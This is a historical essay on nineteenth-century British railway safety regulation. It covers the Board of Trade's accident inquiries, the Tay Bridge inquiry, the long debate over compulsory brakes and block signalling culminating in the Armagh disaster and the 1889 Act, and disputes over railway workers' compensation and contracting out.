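The company pointed out that the trouble had started with the failure of an automatic signal, and argued that more machinery would make men less alert. Tyler partly agreed, and for that reason had never recommended self-acting signals for general use. He thought the answer was a telegraph that prevented misunderstandings. He believed the line would probably need no extra signalmen if the company added one telegraph station towards Brighton and moved the two tunnel signalmen to better positions. He had "no doubt" that the directors would do something of the kind, but according to *1861 Clayton Tunnel*, they did nothing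 at the time.

### The Act of 1871

MPs argued in 1865 about whether the inspectors should have legal powers of inquiry. George Bentinck, who had chaired a committee on railway accidents, wanted the Board to have the power to examine witnesses on oath and demand documents. His seconder said the Board should do by law what it was already doing illegally. Milner Gibson answered that Parliament must have intended the inquiries, because it had required companies to report accidents and had allowed inspectors to examine any line at any time.

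He also thought that formal powers might do harm. If witnesses testified on oath and each side had barristers, the companies would treat an inquiry as a prosecution, and the inspector might never find the real cause. Another speaker, recorded in Hansard, expected the same result. Lawyers for injured passengers already used the inspectors' findings and could call the inspectors as witnesses, so having to testify on oath would give the men involved even more reason to hide the truth. This objection was serious because, although courts could not admit the companies' own accident returns, nothing protected what a driver told an inspector. Bentinck withdrew when he learned that a Royal Commission would consider railway safety.

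The *Regulation of Railways Act 1871* allowed the Board of Trade to order an inspector to inquire into the cause of any accident that companies had to report, so the ordinary inquiry no longer depended on the companies' goodwill. If the Board thought an accident needed a fuller inquiry, it could order a formal investigation in open court. A judge, a magistrate or another person the Board named could hold it, with an inspector or other expert to assist. The court could summon anybody, compel people to produce books and papers, and take evidence on oath. The Board had to publish every report from either kind of inquiry.

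Companies also had to report more accidents. The original wording, in the Irish Statute Book, covered any accident in the working of a railway that killed or injured "any person whomsoever". It also covered collisions involving passenger trains and derailments of passenger trains, even if nobody was hurt. The Board could add other kinds of dangerous accident and could demand notice by telegraph. A company that failed to report faced a penalty of up to £20. Companies now had to report a platelayer's death just as they did a passenger's. The law allowed the Board to send an inspector to investigate such a death but did not require it to, and ORR dates formal powers over accidents to staff only from 1900.

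The Act also let a coroner holding an inquest on a railway death ask the Board for an inspector or other expert to sit with him, which addressed part of Galton's complaint. But it gave the Board no power to make a company carry out a recommendation.

Yolland used the new arrangements after a Great Western train derailed at Shipton-on-Cherwell, near Oxford, on Christmas Eve 1874, killing 34 people. He followed the marks on the sleepers back along the track and traced the derailment to a broken wheel on a small carriage next to the engine. After the wheel broke, the driver braked hard, and the heavier carriages behind crushed the small one. A public inquiry added further details.

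### The bridges at Chester and Dundee

The inspectors had a more awkward task when they had approved the structure that failed. On 24 May 1847 a cast-iron girder broke under a train on the new bridge over the River Dee at Chester. The carriages fell into the river and five people died. Robert Stephenson, a leading railway engineer, had designed the bridge, and an inspector had approved it before it opened the previous autumn.

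Stephenson maintained that the train had left the rails and struck the girder. Captain Simmons of the Royal Engineers, who investigated the accident, thought that repeated bending had weakened the iron. The inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death, so nobody faced trial, but the jury also condemned girders of this kind and asked the government to investigate similar bridges. A Royal Commission tested iron beams for two years. It reported in 1849 that laws on the form and proportions of iron bridges would be very unwise, because engineers were now alert to the danger and should be free to improve their designs. Stephenson's career hardly suffered, and he entered Parliament in the summer of 1847.

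Thomas Bouch engineered the railway bridge over the Tay at Dundee, which was nearly two miles long. Major-General Hutchinson inspected it for the Board in February 1878. He ran heavy engines across it and found it sound, but recommended a speed limit of 25 miles an hour. He also wrote that he would like to see how a train behaved on it in a high wind, but the bridge opened before he had done so. On the night of 28 December 1879, the central spans fell in a gale with a train on them, killing everyone on board.

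The Board ordered a formal investigation under the 1871 Act by Henry Rothery, a lawyer who normally investigated shipwrecks, William Barlow, a leading civil engineer, and Yolland, by then the Board's chief inspector. They agreed on most of the facts. According to Hansard's report of a Commons debate in July 1880, they concluded that the cross-bracing between the iron columns, and its fastenings, had been too weak for the gale. Workmen had tightened the ties in the bracing before Hutchinson's visit, so he saw them at their best. Many worked loose afterwards, which was a sign of weakness. The company had not enforced his speed limit, and trains often ran much faster.

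The three members of the Tay Bridge inquiry disagreed about whether to assign blame. Rothery named people, and held Bouch mainly responsible for the bridge's bad design, construction and maintenance. Yolland and Barlow signed a shorter report without him and told him that allocating blame was outside their terms of reference, according to *A conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge disaster inquiry* (2024). Both positions had some support in the Act, under which a court was to report the causes and circumstances of an accident and any observations it thought right to make. The Spectator sided with Rothery. It thought his report gave the public the information it needed, and it wanted the Board to instruct future courts on the point.

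Yolland had a personal reason to avoid the subject of blame. *Court of Inquiry Findings* quotes a letter that Bouch sent him in October 1869, while designing the bridge, to ask what load to assume and whether to allow for wind. The inspectors usually ignored wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. The spans that fell were longer, so the advice did not excuse Bouch, but Yolland had given it and was now judging Bouch's work. Hutchinson, whom the Open University's *Tay Bridge disaster* names as one of the main witnesses on the bridge's stability, was Yolland's subordinate. The 1840 Act had kept recent railway directors out of the inspectorate, but no similar rule stopped an inspector from sitting on an inquiry into his own department's advice.

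The Board received very little blame. Yolland and Barlow pointed out that it had never issued a rule about wind pressure, and that the engineering profession had no settled rule either, so Hutchinson had not ignored any standard when he passed the bridge. The government had also always defined approval narrowly, and Milner Gibson had told the Commons in 1865 that the Board did not guarantee a line by letting it open. Bouch, who had no such protection, lost the commission to design a bridge over the Forth and died in October 1880, four months after the reports appeared.

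Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, credit the Tay Bridge disaster with important changes in how bridges were designed, built and inspected. In 1881 a committee on wind pressure recommended that engineers allow for 56 pounds per square foot, and this became the standard for new railway bridges. Yolland also inspected Bouch's other work. At Montrose he found the piers of the South Esk viaduct out of true, and the structure failed when he tested it. He recommended a wider, more stable replacement that could carry two tracks. The directors of the North British Railway, whose Tay Bridge had collapsed, did not "feel free to adopt this suggestion", and the Board let them build a cheaper, single-track viaduct.

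## The long argument over compulsory safety equipment, 1856 to 1895

When a company ignored an inspector's advice about a line that was already open, the Board of Trade could do little more than repeat the advice. From the 1850s, much of that advice concerned the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes. All three worked well long before Parliament required them. Inspectors, peers and railway directors argued for more than thirty years about whether to make them compulsory, and some inspectors were opposed.

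### What the equipment did

The block system kept trains apart by distance. A company divided its line into sections with a signal box at each end, and a signalman could not let a train into a section until the man at the far end had reported that the previous train had left it. *Absolute Block*, a guide on the Railsigns website, describes the instruments in the two boxes, which continuously showed both men whether the section was occupied.

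The block system prevented one train from running into the back of another. Captain Galton counted 16 collisions of that kind among the 71 accidents that inspectors investigated in 1856. In one of them, a coal train left Rugby eight minutes behind a passenger train that was travelling at about 25 miles an hour. The coal train's driver, who had never been on the line before, ran at 40 and hit the passenger train at Birdingbury just as it was about to leave the station. Under the block system, a signalman would have held the coal train back until the passenger train had left.

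The instruments could not detect a train, so the system still depended on the men who worked them. Galton's report for the Board of Trade includes three collisions in 1856 on lines that already used the telegraph in this way. In one, a clerk forgot that a train had passed him and let the next one follow it. In another, a signalman at Nash Mills reported the line clear before he noticed that a coal train had broken down just beyond his box.

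Interlocking was a safety measure for junctions, where early points and signals worked separately and a signalman could show a clear signal while the points lay the wrong way. Some companies relied on self-acting points, which were supposed to return to their usual position by themselves. Ten of the accidents in 1856 happened at facing points, where one track divides into two ahead of the train, and eight of those involved self-acting points that nobody was holding. At Deptford, a Greenwich train ran through such points onto the wrong line and met another train coming towards it.

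In an interlocked signal box, machinery connects the levers in one frame so that the signalman cannot clear a signal until the points are set for it. While that signal is clear, he cannot move the points or clear a signal for a conflicting route. This protects trains when he pulls the wrong lever, but not when he forgets that a train is standing on the line, which is why the inspectors also wanted the block system.

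Drivers who saw danger ahead could not always stop in time. Most trains had hand brakes on the tender and in the guards' vans, and several men had to apply them separately. In an 1879 debate recorded by Hansard, the MP Arthur Peel described an accident on the London and North Western in 1877. The driver was travelling at 40 miles an hour and had 1,500 yards' warning, but his train was still moving at six miles an hour when it reached a 30-yard gap in the rails. Afterwards some wheel tyres were hot, some lukewarm and some cold, because four men had put on their brakes at four different times.

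A continuous brake let one man brake every vehicle in a train. In the simple vacuum brake, the engine sucked air out of a pipe along the train to apply the brakes. If the pipe came apart, air got in and the brakes came off. An automatic brake stayed off while the pipe was intact and came on if it broke. Either type could stop a train short of an obstruction, but only the automatic type could hold carriages that had come loose from their engine.

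### The divided-responsibility objection

In his report for 1856, Galton traced most accidents to the managers and made a strong case for better equipment. He thought a very large majority of the collisions would not have happened if every driver had been able to stop within three or four hundred yards. Even so, he advised against a law requiring companies to fit any equipment.

Galton argued that every way of working a railway contains some danger and needs adjusting to particular circumstances. Companies were constantly improving their methods, and a standard that Parliament fixed in 1857 would get in the way of a better one in 1860. When the standard created new dangers, Parliament would have to pass another Act or give a department power to change the rules. The department would then be partly managing the railways. This would relieve the managers of responsibility, he wrote, "without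 practically placing it on any one else".

If Parliament had required a particular brake and it had failed, the managers would have replied that they had fitted what the law required, and the injured passengers could not have sued Parliament or the Board. Galton thought it safer to leave the whole responsibility with the company and expose its mistakes through public inquiries. He believed that shareholders already had the same interest in safety as the public, because accidents cost them money in damages and repairs.

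That was roughly true of accidents to passengers. But under the rule of common employment, a company usually paid nothing when a shunter died between the buffers of two wagons. Galton criticised the British couplings and preferred a central one like that on American railways, but about making the change he said only that converting so many vehicles would be expensive and difficult. Shareholders had little financial reason to make the change, and public inquiries would not have altered that.

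His fear that companies would stop answering for accidents is harder to assess. A government inspector's approval of the line had not protected the Brighton company from liability in Carpue's case. But judges excused companies for fires because Parliament had authorised steam engines, and the Board took very little blame for the Tay Bridge. A company that fitted a compulsory brake, maintained it and used it properly might well have escaped paying if the brake failed. It would have had to show, however, that its servants had not been careless, and most accidents involved some carelessness.

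His point about freezing improvement had one clear example. An Act of 1868 required trains that ran twenty miles without stopping to have a Board-approved means of communication between passengers and crew. In the 1879 debate a railway director named Tennant told the Commons that the Board had approved a device, the companies had adopted it, and the Board had then withdrawn its approval, after which the Act became a dead letter.

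Peel answered that the law need not choose the device. He said nobody expected one system of brakes to last forever. Each company could pick its own, provided the brake met conditions based on experience. This answers much of the objection, because a company that chooses its own brake can hardly blame the government for the choice. But somebody still had to write conditions that were neither too vague to enforce nor so exact that only one manufacturer could meet them.

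### Advice, new lines and returns

The Board had been pressing companies about brakes since a circular of 1844, and it sent another in 1858. Peel found the inspectors' reports monotonous because the inspectors so often concluded that continuous brakes would have prevented the accident or made it less serious. After an accident in March 1875 at Bedford, where the Midland and the London and North Western crossed on the level, Tyler recommended interlocking. According to Hansard, the President of the Board, Sir Charles Adderley, told the Commons that he could not compel the companies to adopt it. The county's grand jury had also complained about the crossing, and the North Western's chairman said the company was about to act on its complaint.

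The Board had far more power over new lines, whose opening it could postpone, and from 1871 over new stations and junctions on existing lines. Byles explains in *First Principles of Railway Signalling* that the Board set out its requirements in a memorandum, which it revised as practice improved. It asked only for equipment that the leading railways had already tested. Byles thought this helped standardise signalling, especially on small and unprogressive lines.

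It also produced what he calls a curious anomaly. A quiet new branch might open with every modern safeguard while a busy old main line had none, and the Board could not order safeguards for the main line even after an accident they would have prevented. Opponents of compulsion rarely addressed the fact that the Board had for years been prescribing equipment on new lines without taking over the companies' liability to passengers.

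Parliament next made the companies report on their safety equipment. An Act of 1873, in the Irish Statute Book, set out a form on which each company listed the places where passenger lines met or crossed other lines. The company had to state how many of these had points and signals interlocked as the inspectors usually required, and how many did not. A second form covered the mileage worked by telegraph. From 1878 companies also had to report every six months on their continuous brakes, including the miles that trains ran with and without them and any failures.

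The forms did not require companies to fit any equipment, but they let MPs compare companies. Tennant, although he was a director, gave the Board most of the credit for the spread of block signals and interlocking. He said the companies had disliked these improvements at first, but the improvements had since proved worthwhile, even financially. Peel observed that accidents from defective points and signals had fallen a great deal in six years, while accidents from inadequate brakes had risen considerably.

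One likely reason for the difference is that a company could signal its own line without consulting anybody, but its carriages ran over other companies' lines. Hansard records a peer pointing out in May 1876 that through carriages from London to Inverness crossed four or five companies' systems. If each company had a different brake, the driver could not work them together, and the crew had to use hand brakes. A company that fitted good brakes early got the full benefit only if its neighbours chose the same kind.

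### The Newark trials and the Royal Commission

A Royal Commission on Railway Accidents began work in 1874. It asked drivers and guards how far a train took to stop, and their answers were mostly guesses. So in June 1875 the Commissioners arranged six days of trials near Newark. Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes* reprints an account of the trials by Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner. Eight kinds of brake competed, each on a train of an engine and thirteen carriages, and the trains made about seventy runs.

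Trains with only hand brakes took an average of 1,120 yards to stop from 47 miles an hour. The Westinghouse automatic brake, an American invention worked by compressed air, did best. From its performance the Commissioners concluded that a train travelling at 50 miles an hour on the level ought to stop within 275 yards. Railway officials had not expected their ordinary trains to do so badly. Thomas Harrison, an engineer who sat on the Commission, wrote that after the trials everyone admitted the need for much more brake power.

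The Commission reported in 1877 and recommended a law requiring every train to have enough brake power to stop within 500 yards in all circumstances. Harrison explained that the longer distance allowed for bad weather, slippery rails and steep gradients. The proposed rule did not specify a device, so a company could meet it with any brake that was good enough, including one not yet invented.

But the report opened by declaring that it would be highly injudicious for Parliament to interfere in the details of railway management. In the Lords that April, Viscount Bury attacked the Commission for stating this principle and then making twelve recommendations that broke it, according to Hansard. Only four Commissioners had signed without comment. The chairman, Earl De La Warr, had written his own report. Harrison had signed the main report and then disputed nearly every point of it in another.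 Another Commissioner, Ayrton, had attended closely but refused to sign or give a written opinion.

Bury asked the Lords to resolve that direct interference tended to increase the danger of accidents "by dividing responsibility". He relied partly on Tyler, who had told the Commission that making the Board choose between rival brakes would be extremely unwise. Bury also thought the danger was small. Train accidents had killed 155 passengers in more than 1,800 million journeys over four years. He suggested that if Parliament legislated, it should put its requirements in an Act and let the Board excuse companies from them where reasonable. Parliament did something close to this twelve years later.

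The deaths were rare, but that did not show they were unavoidable. The MP William Baxter told the Commons in 1879 that officials had investigated 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876. Efficient brakes might have prevented or mitigated 952 of them, or 77 per cent. That figure depends on inspectors' judgements of what might have happened, and "mitigated" could mean anything from a slight reduction in harm to a large one. Still, the Newark trials make it plausible that most collisions would have been milder if trains could have stopped in a quarter of the distance.

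### The battle of the brakes

The government preferred to wait. Hansard records Adderley saying in April 1877 that it would first ask the companies what they would do voluntarily. On 30 August the Board sent them a circular with five conditions for a good continuous brake. The brake should stop trains efficiently, act instantly and be easy for drivers and guards to apply; apply itself in an accident; work on every vehicle; be used every day; and be made of durable materials. The Board warned that companies which did not exert themselves would bring on interference that neither side wanted.

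According to Adams, at most one brake besides the Westinghouse met all five conditions. This was awkward because Tyler had retired from the inspectorate and announced that May that he was considering an offer to join the Westinghouse company. At the same meeting, one engineer called his paper an "elaborate puff" for the brake. The trials had already shown that the Westinghouse worked best, but directors who disliked the circular could now say that the advice was not impartial.

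Railway engineers had interests of their own. The locomotive superintendent of the London and North Western was part inventor and owner of the brake his company used. The Board told the company that the brake did not meet the conditions, and that "a heavy personal responsibility" would fall on those to blame if a better brake might have prevented an accident. The directors replied politely and carried on, and by the end of June 1879 they had 2,052 carriages with the brake. Baxter reported that the chairman, Moon, did not believe any man in his senses would risk running trains with a self-acting brake.

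Progress elsewhere was slow. At the end of 1878, about a sixth of passenger engines and a fifth of carriages in the United Kingdom had continuous brakes of any kind. The companies had equipped 3 per cent of engines and 4 per cent of carriages in the second half of that year. At that rate they would have finished the carriages in about 1888 and the engines in about 1892. Adams's count in 1879 works out at about 19 per cent of engines and 25 per cent of carriages. But the simple vacuum brake, which was not automatic, was about twice as common as the Westinghouse, so many of the vehicles counted as equipped would need altering later.

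In the 1879 debate, Colonel Makins, defending the companies, put the price of an automatic brake at about £60 for an engine and £27 to £30 for every other vehicle, excluding fitting. His own company would have to spend £75,000 to £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year on upkeep. This was a large sum, although the New Cross collision alone had cost the Brighton company about £50,000 in damages. He also feared that patent owners would double their prices once Parliament made brakes compulsory. That was a good reason not to require a particular patented brake, but a weaker one against a general requirement that several makers could meet.

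Some also objected that better brakes would make men careless. Bury expected drivers to run at full speed until the last moment. Knowles, who spoke for the London and North Western, had heard good engineers say that passengers were safer without continuous brakes if the block system was properly applied. Peel thought it odd to deny men a magnificent instrument because they might rely on it too much. Galton had found that drivers using the old methods also put off braking, because the danger signal nearly always changed as they came up to it.

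Makins, who opposed compulsion, also asked the Board to indicate more closely which brake it wanted. He said the Board would be accepting serious responsibility, but the companies would then know exactly what to do. A company's own spokesman was now asking for something close to what Galton had feared. Tennant also opposed compulsion but disagreed with Makins, arguing that the companies' responsibility was the public's best safeguard and that nobody should transfer it to the Board.

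The Board would not choose a brake, and in July 1878, according to Hansard, its President also refused to organise a competitive trial. He said the companies should now decide. They did not agree on a brake, and ten years later Parliament had still not required one. Adams, who collected his studies of accidents in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), had expected the non-automatic brake to survive until "some not-to-be forgotten catastrophe of the first magnitude".

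### Armagh, 12 June 1889

On 12 June 1889 about 940 people, roughly two-thirds of them children, boarded a Sunday school excursion train at Armagh, in the north of Ireland, for a day on the coast at Warrenpoint. The line climbed steeply out of the town for more than three miles, and the train had a simple vacuum brake. The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* gives the evidence taken by Major-General Hutchinson, the inspector who had approved the Tay Bridge.

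The driver, Thomas McGrath, had been a driver for two years and had never driven on this line. His instructions were for thirteen vehicles, but the train had fifteen. He objected, and by his account the station-master replied that other drivers did not grumble. James Elliott, chief clerk in the traffic manager's office, was in charge of the excursion and suggested having the next train's engine push them up the hill. McGrath had decided that he could manage and declined, and Elliott let him have his way.

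They left at about 10.15, with many of the carriage doors locked on both sides to keep out people without tickets. The engine lost speed and stopped at 10.33, about 200 yards from the top. Elliott decided to divide the train. The engine would take the first five vehicles to the next station, a mile and a half on, and come back for the other ten.

To divide the train, William Moorhead, a porter acting as a guard, had to disconnect the brake pipe. This let in air and released the vacuum brakes on the rear vehicles. After that, only one hand brake, in the van at the back, and some stones under the wheels held ten loaded vehicles on a slope of one in 75. The other acting guard, Thomas Henry, said he had screwed the brake down. He then got out on Elliott's orders to put more stones under the wheels, leaving passengers in the compartment with the brake handle.

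Moorhead uncoupled the carriages, and at first nothing moved. Then McGrath let his engine roll back a foot or so to get started and bumped the rear portion. The carriages crushed the stones and pushed the van downhill. Henry climbed back in and tried to tighten the brake with the help of two passengers, but the handle would not turn further. Moorhead ran after the carriages to recouple them and fell over some old rails beside the line.

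The next train had left Armagh at about 10.39. The line did not use the block system, and its rules required only ten minutes between passenger trains. The driver, Murphy, saw the carriages coming when they were about 500 yards away and slowed to about five miles an hour. They hit his engine at about 40 miles an hour, on an embankment 46 feet high, and the last three vehicles broke to pieces. Murphy's train also split, and its two halves ran back towards Armagh until he and his guard stopped them with hand brakes.

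By the time Hutchinson reported on 8 July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged fifteen or under, and the company had counted 260 injured. Other accounts give 80 deaths, and The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* gives 88.

On 22 June Hutchinson repeated the journey with the same engine, a similar train and an experienced driver. It reached the top without difficulty at about 15 miles an hour. He then divided the train and had the front part bump the rear, and the hand brake held all ten vehicles. He concluded that on the day of the accident either Henry had not applied the brake fully or a passenger had moved the handle while Henry was outside, and he gave Henry the benefit of the doubt.

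Hutchinson held Elliott most responsible. Elliott had not tested the hand brake before dividing the train, and had called Henry away from it. The rules also required a guard to go back 1,200 yards at once to stop any following train, but nobody had gone. Hutchinson reckoned that waiting for the next engine to push would have caused hardly any delay. He also criticised McGrath, the station-master, and the foreman who had chosen the engine and the driver. Elliott was already in prison when Hutchinson questioned him. He was tried for manslaughter. The first jury failed to agree, and a second acquitted him.

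Hutchinson did not include the directors in this list, although their choice of brake was the main subject of his recommendations. An automatic brake would have come on in the rear carriages as soon as Moorhead parted the pipe. It would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, whatever Elliott did. The block system would not have stopped the carriages from running away, but it would have kept Murphy's train at Armagh, and the carriages would have lost speed on the level before they reached it, or run into a siding. The line had opened in 1864, before inspectors began to require the block system on new lines.

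The company, the Great Northern of Ireland, was among those that had lagged behind. Hansard records that in July an MP asked whether it used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles, and whether any of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the conditions the Board had published twelve years earlier.

### The Act of 1889

Sir Michael Hicks Beach, President of the Board of Trade, had promised to make automatic brakes compulsory if Hutchinson found that they would have prevented the accident. His first Bill would also have let the Board order improved couplings, which spared men from going between wagons, and bridges in place of dangerous level crossings. On 23 July, according to Hansard, he told the Commons that he had met "very large and persistent opposition" to the coupling clauses. He offered to drop them if the House would give the Bill its second reading that night, but one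 member's objection delayed it.

With the session nearly over, he withdrew the Bill and brought in a shorter one without the disputed clauses. According to Hansard, he argued for it on 2 August by reading from Hutchinson's report and listing accidents from 1888 that the block system or better brakes might have prevented. Later in the debate, the MP for Crewe blamed the loss of the coupling clauses more on the owners of private goods wagons than on the railway companies. The last speaker, Brunner, repeated the old objection that passengers and railwaymen would be safer if officials did not choose the equipment. The House still gave the Bill its second reading, and it became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the accident.

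The Regulation of Railways Act 1889 let the Board order any company to adopt the block system and interlock points and signals on its passenger lines, and to use continuous brakes on its passenger trains. The brakes had to meet five conditions much like those of 1877: they had to act instantly, apply themselves if their mechanism came apart, work on every vehicle, be used daily, and be durable and easy to maintain. According to Hansard, Lord Balfour told the Lords that the Board would accept any brake that met all five, and that several in regular use already did.

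The Act worked through orders to individual companies and set no deadline of its own. Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889*, on a website about the Ffestiniog Railway, quotes the section that let the Board set a time limit in each order and allow exceptions. A company that disobeyed faced legal proceedings. To fund the work, companies could issue debentures, a form of secured loan, which could rank ahead of their existing ones. The Earl of Morley thought the power to put new lenders ahead of old ones was a strong one to give. It mattered most to small, poor companies, which might otherwise have said they could not pay.

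The work went on into the mid-1890s. According to Byles, the Board applied the orders without defining the block system or interlocking for double lines, and left each company to choose its own method. It was stricter about single lines and named three acceptable systems for them. It excused some stretches where no company could keep strictly to one train in a section, and made special rules for trains that carried both goods and passengers. On the main points, then, the companies still had to decide how to comply and answer to passengers in court for how well they did it.

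### How much the Act changed

For many companies the Act made little difference to signalling. Byles says that most railways had installed signals and safety appliances voluntarily and early, and Tennant's speech shows that some had done so under pressure from the inspectors. The Great Northern of Ireland and a number of others had not installed them, despite repeated advice. The Act's main effect on signalling was to bring these companies up to the standard the better ones had already reached.

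The Act probably changed more about brakes. At the rate companies were fitting continuous brakes in 1879, most carriages would have had them by the time of Armagh, and Balfour confirmed in 1889 that a very large number did. But not every continuous brake would hold a divided train. The simple vacuum brake would not, yet companies had been free to choose it because it was cheap and easy to understand, and a train could run for years without exposing this weakness. The Act ended that choice. It also partly solved the problem of through carriages, since every company now had to meet the same conditions, though not with the same brake.

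The freeze on improvement that Galton had warned of proved mostly avoidable, because the Board could modify its orders and the Act required only what leading companies had already tried. That caution meant the law followed good practice by many years, and passengers on backward lines ran the extra risk in the meantime. The Board also gained no general power to require whatever an inspector recommended after an accident, so any new device would need the companies' goodwill or another Act.

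Goods trains and goods yards stayed outside the orders, and shunters went on stepping between the wagons. On 5 August Francis Channing, the MP who had pressed hardest for safer couplings, tried to put a coupling clause back into the Bill. Hansard records that Hicks Beach praised his moderation but refused because of the pledges he had given to get the Bill through.

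## Hours, compensation and safety rules for railway workers, 1871 to 1914

In late 1871 railwaymen in London passed each other slips of paper, four inches by two, small enough to hide from their employers. The slips announced a meeting on Sunday 3 December at the Winchester Arms in Southwark to press for a ten-hour day, pay for Sunday duty and weekly wages. With help from Michael Bass, the MP for Derby, the men formed the Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants. The Modern Records Centre's *Records of the Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants* dates its founding to 1872, so the union was less than twenty years old when the government dropped its coupling clauses in 1889. *The Railwaymen Volume 1* (Bagwell, 1963) follows the union's campaigns for recognition, shorter hours and fewer accidents up to the first national railway strike in 1911.

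The railway companies refused to negotiate with the union. In the short run this kept safety complaints quiet, but Esbester (2006) argues in *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* that it also drove the union to take those complaints to MPs and the Board of Trade.

The union could use the accident figures that companies had to send the Board. Before 1871 some companies had made no returns, and others had counted only passengers. The 1871 Act required them to include their employees, but the companies still supplied the explanations for accidents. The Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, which reported in 1877, received a memorial from drivers, guards, shunters, platelayers and other grades who disputed how the companies classified the causes. Where a company had blamed the dead man, the workers suggested that the cause was excessive hours or too few staff.

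### What the Act of 1880 changed

The Employers' Liability Act 1880 let an injured worker, or his family if he died, sue his employer as a stranger could, but only in certain situations. These included injuries caused by a defect in equipment that the person responsible had negligently left unrepaired, and injuries caused by the negligence of a superintendent or of a man whose orders the worker had to obey. A clause specific to railways also made the company liable for the negligence of a man in charge of a signal, points, an engine or a train. If a guard died because a signalman cleared the line too soon, his widow could now claim. The Act limited damages to three years' earnings for a man of the same grade.

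Common employment survived everywhere else. If one platelayer dropped a rail on another's foot, or one porter let a wagon door fall on another, the company still owed nothing. *Is the Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969 Fit for Purpose?* describes the other defences that employers kept, under which a worker lost his case if he had accepted the risk or if his own negligence had contributed to the accident. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a rock fell on a man working beneath a moving load. The House of Lords used the case to narrow the defence of accepted risk, distinguishing between knowing about a danger and agreeing to bear it. In 1877 the man injured in the railway tunnel had lost largely because he knew that trains were running past him.

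H. H. Asquith, the Home Secretary, told the Commons in 1893 that only about 10 per cent of accidents to railway servants gave a right to damages under the existing law. Most of the rest were the injured man's own fault, nobody's fault, or the fault of a workmate to whom the Act did not apply.

### The London and North Western's bargain

The Act did not forbid contracting out, in which workers agreed to give up their new rights, usually in return for membership of an insurance fund. In 1882 judges confirmed that such agreements were binding, in a case against the Earl of Dudley over a miner's death.

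The London and North Western Railway had already been giving £1,500 a year to the staff insurance fund that Findlay praised, and after the Act passed it offered to raise this to £23,000 if the men contracted out. According to Hansard, the President of the Board of Trade told the Commons in 1886 that the company said 53,000 men had agreed voluntarily, and that it had then made the agreement a condition of employment for every new workman. An Irish MP asked whether the company had dismissed men who refused, and the President said he had no information.

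By 1893 the company was paying more than £17,000 a year into this fund and £7,000 into a separate one for locomotive men, according to a question in Hansard. Both payments depended on contracting out. It gave another £8,000 to a benefit society without that condition.

Asquith's Employers' Liability Bill of 1893 would have abolished common employment, removed the limit on damages and made contracting out void. The company's directors said they would stop paying into the two funds if it passed. The member for Crewe, a railway town, proposed a clause to exempt existing schemes if the men approved them in a secret ballot.

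In the debate of 9 November, as reported in Hansard, the Scottish Liberal William Hunter argued that the North Western's scheme treated the worst injuries badly. He accepted that its payments for temporary disablement, which made up 98 per cent of cases, were adequate. But the men's own contributions had paid for £62 of the £100 maximum for a death. The Brighton company's fund paid up to £200, although its best-paid men subscribed less than half as much. Deaths and permanent disablements were only 2 per cent of the North Western's cases but took 43 per cent of the money. Hunter thought the cost of these cases explained why the directors were so attached to the scheme, since matching Brighton's scale would have cost about £13,000 a year more.

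He suggested letting each man choose between the fund and the right to sue after his accident instead of on the day he was hired. Men with minor injuries would take the fund's money at once, and only the badly hurt and the bereaved would have reason to sue.

Henry Matthews, Asquith's predecessor as Home Secretary, defended the scheme. Like Findlay, he praised it for paying promptly and without lawyers, whereas the law gave most injured men nothing. Juries seldom awarded even the maximum that the 1880 Act allowed. He also insisted that the men's own ballot had shown they wanted the scheme.

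Another supporter, Bryn Roberts, described a meeting of railwaymen at Holyhead the week before. A speaker had asked which of his workmates would dare to give evidence for his widow against the company. Nobody had an answer, and the meeting voted unanimously to keep the insurance society. Doubting that workmates would testify was a sensible reason to prefer the society, but it makes it harder to call the choice free. The men had grounds for their fear, since in 1892 the House of Commons had admonished directors of the Cambrian Railways for dismissing a station-master, John Hood, who had given evidence to its committee on railway hours.

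### Whether liability made employers careful

Opponents of contracting out also argued that it led to more deaths, because an employer who had settled all claims in advance for a fixed yearly sum had less reason to prevent accidents. Matthews argued that making employers pay would not make their workers more careful, just as beating a whipping boy had never made a French prince learn his lessons. But the Bill's supporters wanted to influence the employers, who set the hours and bought the equipment.

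The Earl of Dudley, son of the colliery owner in the 1882 case, made a better argument in the Lords that December. According to Hansard, he said that if Parliament banned contracting out, employers would insure themselves with a company and would again pay a fixed sum. The North Western was spending £20,000 a year on its schemes and could insure against its whole legal liability for £5,000 or £6,000.

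For a company with about 60,000 men, that premium comes to two shillings a man per year or less. So the law that Hunter and his allies wanted the men to keep put very little financial pressure on the company. Even if the company had paid every claim itself, the saving from fewer accidents would have paid for very little new equipment. Asquith's Bill might have raised the cost by letting workers sue over any colleague's negligence and by removing the limit on damages, but nobody could say by how much.

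Dudley also gave the Board of Trade's figures for the two railways before and after their men contracted out.

| Railway | Men employed per fatal accident, 1878 | 1888 | Men employed per minor accident, 1878 | 1888 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London and North Western | 432 | 1,058 | 78 | 92 |
| London, Brighton and South Coast | 333 | 1,638 | 111 | 239 |

On both lines a man was much less likely to die at work in 1888 than ten years earlier, which makes it hard to argue that contracting out had made the railways more dangerous. But the figures compare two single years, during a decade when companies were fitting block signals, interlocking and better brakes. They also include no railway whose men had kept their right to sue. Dudley mentioned one, the Midland, which contributed too little to ask its men to give up that right, but he gave no figures for it. A faster fall in deaths there would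 have strengthened the case for the Bill.

The Lords voted to allow contracting out, and the government abandoned the Bill in early 1894 rather than accept the change. *Experience Counts* (Asher, 2003) records that the union movement protested with one of the largest rallies ever held in Hyde Park. It also notes that Asquith himself had thought the typical worker would gain more from a guaranteed payment than from a lawsuit. Many trade unionists cared more about preventing accidents. Hunter had said in 1892 that workers "fear that if the employer is insured he will be careless".

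### Hours of work

In 1893 Parliament passed an Act on railwaymen's working hours. Inspectors had been reporting on long shifts, like those at Clayton Tunnel, for decades. MPs sympathetic to the unions promoted the Act, but Esbester points out that they presented it as a protection for passengers, who had more support in Parliament than signalmen did.

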